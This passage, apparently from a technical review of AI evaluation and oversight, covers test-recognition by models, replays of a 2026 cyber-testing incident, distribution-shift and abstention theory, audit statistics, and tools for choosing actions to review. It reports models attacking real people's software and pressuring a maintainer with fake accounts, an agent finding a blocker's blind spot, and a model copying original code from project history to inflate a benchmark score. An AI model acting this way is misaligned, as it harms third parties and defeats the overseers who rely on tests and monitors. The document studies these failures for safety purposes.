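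The two findings are compatible, because peralice's line mentions measuring behaviour, which also hints at the objective. A model that thinks a test measures persistence may push past a restriction it would respect in ordinary use, whereas one that thinks the test measures honesty may be unusually careful. An overseer therefore cannot assume that tests always make a model look safer than it is. Hsu and Arnesen could measure the gap because they could judge the real tasks, which an overseer without an evaluator cannot do.

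### Replays of the July incident

AISI had an unusual opportunity to compare simulated failures with a real one. In July 2026 it challenged several models to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access left on and the models' cyber safeguards turned off. AISI's *Incident Report* found that in 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of these runs to Claude Mythos 5, which attempted the challenge 43 times. In the worst case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software the target uses. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. According to AISI (2026), no real-world harm resulted.

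Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as simulated, so it may have attacked because it thought nobody real would be harmed. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this explanation by replaying the incident. When an agent's transcript becomes too long, the agent continues from a summary of it. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Mythos 5 then continued from the edited summary, while another AI system invented the responses to its actions. In separate runs, the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether an attack would be acceptable.

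After about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet even with all 16 edits, it attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people.

So the model's stated view of the situation did not control what it did. The models often gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated, such as the presence of a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers also use. All the clearly invalid reasons that the researchers found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers interpret this as motivated reasoning in favour of finishing the task, though they had no details of the training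 that might confirm it. An overseer would have been wrong to dismiss the attacks on the grounds that the model thought it was in a simulation.

Replays explore situations close to one known failure in detail, much like the sampling method that makes small changes to a known crash. To test a wider range of situations, Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models on 100 invented cybersecurity challenges. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge, and how often it stated in its reasoning that the responses to its actions were fabricated.

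| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that responses were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

GPT-6 Astra was right that the responses were fabricated. A model that knows its targets are imaginary may attack more readily than it would in real use, which would make the 32% too high. A model that suspects an alignment test may behave unusually well, which would make its rate too low. Mythos 5 mentioned this suspicion in only 2% of runs, and the newer Anthropic models mentioned it much more often. The fall from 60% to 0.3% between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 could therefore reflect better alignment or better recognition of tests, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell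 which.

A rate of zero can also depend on the test environment. When GPT-5.5 stopped short of an attack, its reasoning was mostly based on practical obstacles, so it might attack in an environment where doing so was easier.

The instructions for generating the scenarios included guidance on what was likely to bring out the behaviour, so these percentages don't estimate how often a model would attack in deployment. Importance sampling could correct for this, but it requires knowing how likely each scenario is in real use, which nobody knows.

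### Making tests more realistic

Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, tried to make these challenges harder to recognise. A language model, usually Opus 5, simulated the network by writing the output of every command that the tested model ran. Mistakes in this output could reveal the simulation. If the simulating model made up a file's fingerprint, for instance, the tested model could calculate the correct one and notice the discrepancy.

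They made four changes. They gave the simulating model tools for things it tended to get wrong, such as fingerprints, and warned it about its common mistakes. They also told it to watch for signs that the tested model had spotted an error and then rewrite the faulty response, and they gave it more turns for these rewrites.

GPT-6 Astra continued to question whether its surroundings were real. It correctly identified a bug in a simulated security check, but it also claimed that a 64-character fingerprint had only 63 characters and must therefore be fake. It often described the same target as real at one point in a run and simulated at another, and it sometimes attacked targets that it had called probably real. Souly and colleagues think that awareness of the simulation may have contributed to the attacks, but they could not determine how much.

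Souly and colleagues took ten scenarios that had often led to attacks and added a sentence stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. In those four runs, the model broke an explicit instruction, regardless of whether it thought the targets were real.

These simulations also lack the main advantage of a simulator with a stored state, because the overseer has no server files to inspect, only a text describing what happened. Souly and colleagues used language models to grade the transcripts and had people check the grading. The scenario fixes which targets are out of scope, so that part of the label is certain, but someone still has to judge whether a piece of code was malicious or a message was meant to deceive. Running the challenge on real, isolated computers would provide a state to inspect and remove many of the inconsistencies,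 but someone would have to build each environment.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model suspects it is in a simulation. One reason to do so is that a model that behaves badly only in simulations will do real damage when it mistakes the real world for one. In the four incidents that Anthropic found in its own records, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

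### Estimating failure without producing it

A model that recognises tests can avoid failing on any sample the overseer draws. ARC is working on a way to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure from the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, without first observing a catastrophic failure. Its rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour, so low error on 100 random inputs, for example, would not count as evidence of low error on average.

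ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple kind of neural network when its inputs follow a bell curve. On average over possible weights, the algorithm reaches a given accuracy with less computation than running the network on random inputs. Trained networks are harder because training gives the weights structure that the estimator must account for. ARC proposes to record that structure as it forms during training, because scrambling could hide it in a finished network, as in the backdoor proof. ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of this step.

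The method would also need a description of real-world inputs, and sampling is the only way to learn how often people make each kind of request. ARC considers relying on samples acceptable here because training may have shaped a model to mislead its overseers, but nothing has shaped the world's inputs to do so. This reasoning is weaker when some inputs come from attackers or other AI systems.

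## Adding abstention, distribution tests and a few true evaluations

The code-review team has measured its detector's recall on planted faults but needs to know how the detector does on real ones. It could let the detector abstain on unfamiliar changes, or test whether incoming changes still resemble the training data. It could also get correct verdicts on a few changes, for instance by having specialists spend a day on each.

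### Declining to judge unfamiliar inputs

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, studied a learner that can abstain. It receives n labelled examples from one distribution and n unlabelled inputs from another, which can differ from the first in any way. The same target function, from a known class of VC dimension d, must give the correct labels for both sets. Their algorithm, Rejectron, has four steps.

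1. Choose a rule h that fits all the labelled examples.
2. Find another rule in the class that also fits them all but disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the unlabelled inputs.
3. Abstain wherever the two rules disagree, and repeat step 2 on the remaining inputs.
4. When no such rule is left, use h to label whatever remains.

Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the unlabelled inputs, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. At the end, h mislabels at most a fraction ε of the unlabelled inputs. If it mislabelled more, the algorithm would not have stopped, because the target function fits the examples and would disagree with h too often. The algorithm also rarely abstains on inputs like the labelled ones, because every rule it uses agrees with h on all the labelled inputs.

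With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of new deployment inputs that the detector mislabels is at most 2ε*, and it abstains on at most a share ε* of inputs from the training distribution, where

ε* = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

For half-planes with n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the guaranteed error ε* is about 16%, which is too high to be useful when 2% of changes are faulty. Reducing it to 0.5% takes about 72 million examples of each kind. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some classes the number of examples has to grow as 1/ε², compared with 1/ε in ordinary learning.

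The theorem still holds if the labelled examples are all planted faults, but the result is then of little use. Suppose the class includes the rule that flags everything. Both this rule and the target function fit the planted faults, and h must disagree with one of them on any sound change. When the algorithm stops, the sound changes it still classifies therefore make up at most 2ε of the stream. It makes few errors, but it returns nearly all of the 9,800 sound changes to the reviewers. To avoid this, the team also needs examples of sound changes, perhaps from an old project whose faults have been found over years of use.

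Suppose the team has such examples, and they resemble today's sound changes, but every real fault looks new. The abstention rate in deployment can exceed the rate on the training distribution by at most the total variation distance between the training and deployment distributions. If planted faults make up 2% of the training data, that distance is 2%, which allows at most 200 extra abstentions per 10,000 changes on average. If today's sound changes look new as well, the distance is 100% and the algorithm may abstain on every change.

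A small group of new failures can still get through. If timing errors are 0.8% of incoming changes and ε is 1%, the algorithm may stop while still passing all of them as sound. Abstaining helps only if the team can act on the changes it gets back, such as by asking the programmer to rewrite them.

### Tests for distribution shift

Some learning algorithms work only if the inputs follow a particular distribution, such as a bell curve. In testable learning, which Rubinfeld and Vasilyan introduced in 2023, the algorithm checks this assumption on its data and may stop without producing a rule. Any rule it produces is nearly as good as the best in its class, and it must produce one if the assumption is true.

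This model assumes that training and deployment inputs have the same distribution. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) drops that assumption. Its learner receives labelled training examples and unlabelled deployment inputs, and either accepts or rejects the whole deployment sample. Two guarantees each hold with probability at least 1 − δ: if the learner accepts, its rule has an error of at most ε in deployment, and if the two input distributions are the same, it accepts. When the distributions differ, the learner may reject the sample even if the shift is harmless.

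Such a test can compare averages. If u is the length of a change and v is the number of files it touches, the learner could compare the averages of u, v, u², v² and uv in the two samples, and reject if any of them differs much. If they all match, it fits a polynomial to the training labels and flags the changes where the polynomial is positive. The method works for target functions that fit between two polynomials with a small average squared gap on the training inputs. The squared gap is a polynomial too, so if enough averages match, its average must also be small in deployment. Comparing averages requires far fewer samples than checking that two distributions are identical.

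A shift test can make learning much slower. A rule is monotone if adding an attribute never turns a flagged input into an unflagged one. When the training inputs are uniformly distributed over k yes-or-no attributes, known algorithms learn monotone rules in time that grows roughly as 2^√k, but Klivans and colleagues proved that any learner with a shift test needs time exponential in k.

Later work extended the approach to more kinds of rule. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) gives the first efficient algorithms for predicting numbers rather than yes-or-no labels, including with some simple neural networks. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) returns to abstaining on individual inputs. Its algorithm repeatedly searches for a region that contains a much larger share of deployment inputs than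 of training inputs, and abstains there. For rules that flag a change if it meets every condition on at least one of s lists, the algorithm cuts the running time from roughly k^√s to k^(log² s), again for uniformly distributed training inputs.

These algorithms all rely on the training inputs having a convenient distribution. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) showed that without such an assumption, rejecting a whole sample is computationally as hard as abstaining input by input. Both are then infeasible under standard assumptions, even for linear threshold rules. But an efficient algorithm exists for these rules if, before seeing the deployment sample, the learner can ask for the labels of inputs it chooses.

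### What a passed test certifies

A passed test certifies low error only if the target function is the same in training and deployment. Suppose 3% of changes call one library function, and these calls were harmless last year. A new version of the library makes them all faulty. The changes look the same as before, so every average matches and the test passes. But a detector that was perfect last year now misses all of these faults. No test on unlabelled changes could reveal this unless the features include the library's version.

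In the earlier bound for domain adaptation, the term λ covers such changes. Here it is at least 3%, because any single rule must be wrong about these calls either last year or this year. Klivans and colleagues proved that no learner of this kind can avoid an error proportional to λ in the worst case. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, gives a training objective that guarantees

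deployment error ≤ λ + measured shift + ε.

Earlier bounds also added the training error. The measured shift depends only on unlabelled inputs, but λ generally cannot be estimated without deployment labels.

The team could use a shift test to check whether the labels it paid for last year are still a good guide to this year's changes. The test is not useful for comparing planted faults with incoming changes, because most incoming changes are sound.

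### Audit arithmetic

Suppose specialists examine a random 500 of the 9,700 changes that the detector did not flag, and find no faults. If a share p of the unflagged changes were faulty, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)^500, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.6%. The team can then be 95% confident that the detector missed no more than about 58 faults. This bound holds even if the planted faults differ from real ones.

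Finding no faults would rule out 120 missed faults, the number if real faults are harder to catch than planted ones, but not 40, the number if they are equally hard. The specialists will probably find some, though. If the detector missed 40, they find about two on average, and none only 12% of the time. If it missed 120, they find about six on average. A team that took four or more as evidence of 120 missed faults would be wrong 15% of the time if the true number was 40, and 13% of the time if it was 120. Getting both error rates below 5% takes about 1,150 audits, with the cut-off at nine faults.

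If the team knows that there are 200 real faults, it can tell the two cases apart with far fewer audits by checking only some of the 300 flagged changes. Of these, 160 (53%) are faulty in the first case and 80 (27%) in the second, and about 35 audits are enough to distinguish these rates. Without knowing the total, the team could use these audits to estimate how many faults the detector caught but not how many it missed.

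Ruling out rarer failures takes more audits, because a sample of n inputs with no failures bounds the failure rate at about 3/n. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million verdicts, all correct.

The specialists' verdicts also have to be correct. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), human auditors flagged 30 of 55 sabotaged cases and 17 of 49 benign ones. If the team's specialists had the same hit rate, a clean sample of 500 would let the team conclude only that there were at most about 106 missed faults, instead of 58. If they also had the same false-alarm rate, they would wrongly report about 170 of the 500 changes as faulty, so they would almost never report a clean sample.

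### Correcting the detector's estimates

Audits can also correct an estimate based on the detector's flags. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a small labelled sample with predictions for a much larger one. For the failure rate, the formula is

estimate = share of all changes flagged − (share of audited changes flagged − share of audited changes faulty).

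The bracketed term, called the rectifier, measures how far the flags overstate the failure rate. Suppose the team audits 500 random incoming changes, flagged or not. The detector flagged 15 of them, eight correctly, and missed two faults, so 10 changes were faulty. The flags overstate the rate by (15 − 10)/500, or 1 percentage point, so the estimate is 3% − 1% = 2%. The method is valid no matter how inaccurate the detector is, as long as the audited changes are a random sample, their labels are correct, and the detector was not trained on them.

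But a bad detector makes the estimate less precise. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula for the variance with yes-or-no labels, and most of that variance comes from the detector's errors. The table applies the formula to the team's two cases, with 500 audits and predictions for 10,000 changes. The last row multiplies the predictions by a weight chosen to minimize the variance, as *PPI++* (2023) proposes.

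| 95% margin of error for the failure rate | Equally hard to catch | Natural faults harder |
|---|---|---|
| Audits alone | 1.23 points | 1.23 points |
| With the detector's predictions | 1.22 points | 1.65 points |
| With weighted predictions | 0.95 points | 1.17 points |

The unweighted predictions barely help in the first case because the detector makes 180 errors per 10,000 changes, almost as many as there are faults. In the second case it makes 340, and using the unweighted predictions is worse than ignoring the detector. The best weight is about 0.5 in the first case and 0.24 in the second. In the first case, weighting makes 500 audits as informative as about 830 without a detector.

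The team might do better by choosing carefully which changes to audit. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested a learned selection rule that needed 10.4% fewer human labels than uniform selection. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead limits the judge's recall and false-positive rate to plausible ranges, which helps most when labels are scarce. The team could not base its recall range on planted faults, because it is trying to find out whether the 80% applies to real faults.

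### Imitating a human overseer

An overseer who can judge some cases might also train a classifier to judge the rest. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried this in *Trial without Error* with agents learning to play Atari games. For about four and a half hours, a person watched every frame and blocked any action that would cause a catastrophe, such as moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen in Pong. A neural network called the Blocker learned to imitate these decisions and then supervised the rest of the training.

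The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders. In Pong, it even worked against an agent that had previously been rewarded for causing them. It did less well in Road Runner, where a bird runs from a coyote and losing a life on the first level counted as a catastrophe. An agent can score more points by dying at the right moment and repeating that level. An early Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote. Saunders and colleagues think the Blocker failed there because the position looked unlike the training examples.

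They spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker. Deaths fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame but never reached zero. The rate for an agent with no oversight was 0.005. The agent was rewarded for finding the Blocker's mistakes, as also happens when lie detectors are used in training.

They also estimated the human time required:

time per verdict × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

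In Pong, collecting 120 catastrophic examples took 0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per catastrophe × 120 catastrophes, or a little over four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, only about one observation in 100,000 was catastrophic, and collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days. At a 2% failure rate, the code-review team would need about 6,000 verdicts to find 120 real faults. Planting faults avoids the need for so many verdicts, but planted faults may not be representative of real ones.

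Saunders and colleagues suggested calling the person back whenever the agent reached an unfamiliar state. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) develops a theory for a related problem, in which a learner imitates an expert in a new environment. Its algorithm, SeqRejectron, follows one policy that fits the expert's demonstrations and stops as soon as any of a small set of other policies that also fit would act differently. A blocker built this way might have stopped in the corner of the Road Runner screen, where the training frames gave little guidance. However, the algorithm's guarantee requires unlabelled recordings of the expert in the new environment, and it does not cover an agent that searches for states where all the policies are wrong together.

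### Choosing what people review

Random audits are inefficient for discovering new kinds of failure. If the detector misses 40 faults among 9,700 changes, reviewers find about one fault per 240 changes they examine. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) describe a tool that selects AI agents' actions for human review without labelled examples of misbehaviour. It compares groups, such as different models on the same benchmark.

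1. A language model summarizes each action in general terms, leaving out details such as file names.
2. The tool places the summaries on a two-dimensional map, with similar actions close together.
3. It looks for regions that contain more of one group's actions than the others'.
4. It suggests actions from these regions for a person to examine, spreading its choices across the map.

On Commit0, a coding benchmark in which agents rewrite deleted code, the map showed an unusual cluster of actions by MiniMax-M2.5. The model was searching the project's history for the original code and copying it. After the maintainers removed the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models' scores fell by about 12 points each. On another benchmark, a language model judge had called a similar exploit a routine step until the researchers gave it a report describing the exploit.

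Across three tests, reviewers following the tool's suggestions would find the first confirmed misbehaviour within about four actions, 6 to 23 times sooner than with random selection. These tests suited the method because the misbehaviour was concentrated in one group. Zhong and colleagues note that the advantage shrinks if misbehaviour is spread equally across groups, and that a failure in a single run may not form a visible cluster.

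The team would still need random audits to estimate a failure rate, because the tool is designed to pick unusual actions. But if the tool uncovered timing errors, for example, the team could start planting them.

New examples can make a detector worse. Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating to the instructions of four language-model monitors. At a 5% false-positive rate, GPT-4.1's recall rose from 36% to 44%, but GPT-5.4-mini's fell from 86% to 58%, possibly because the examples made it focus too narrowly on the kinds of cheating they showed.
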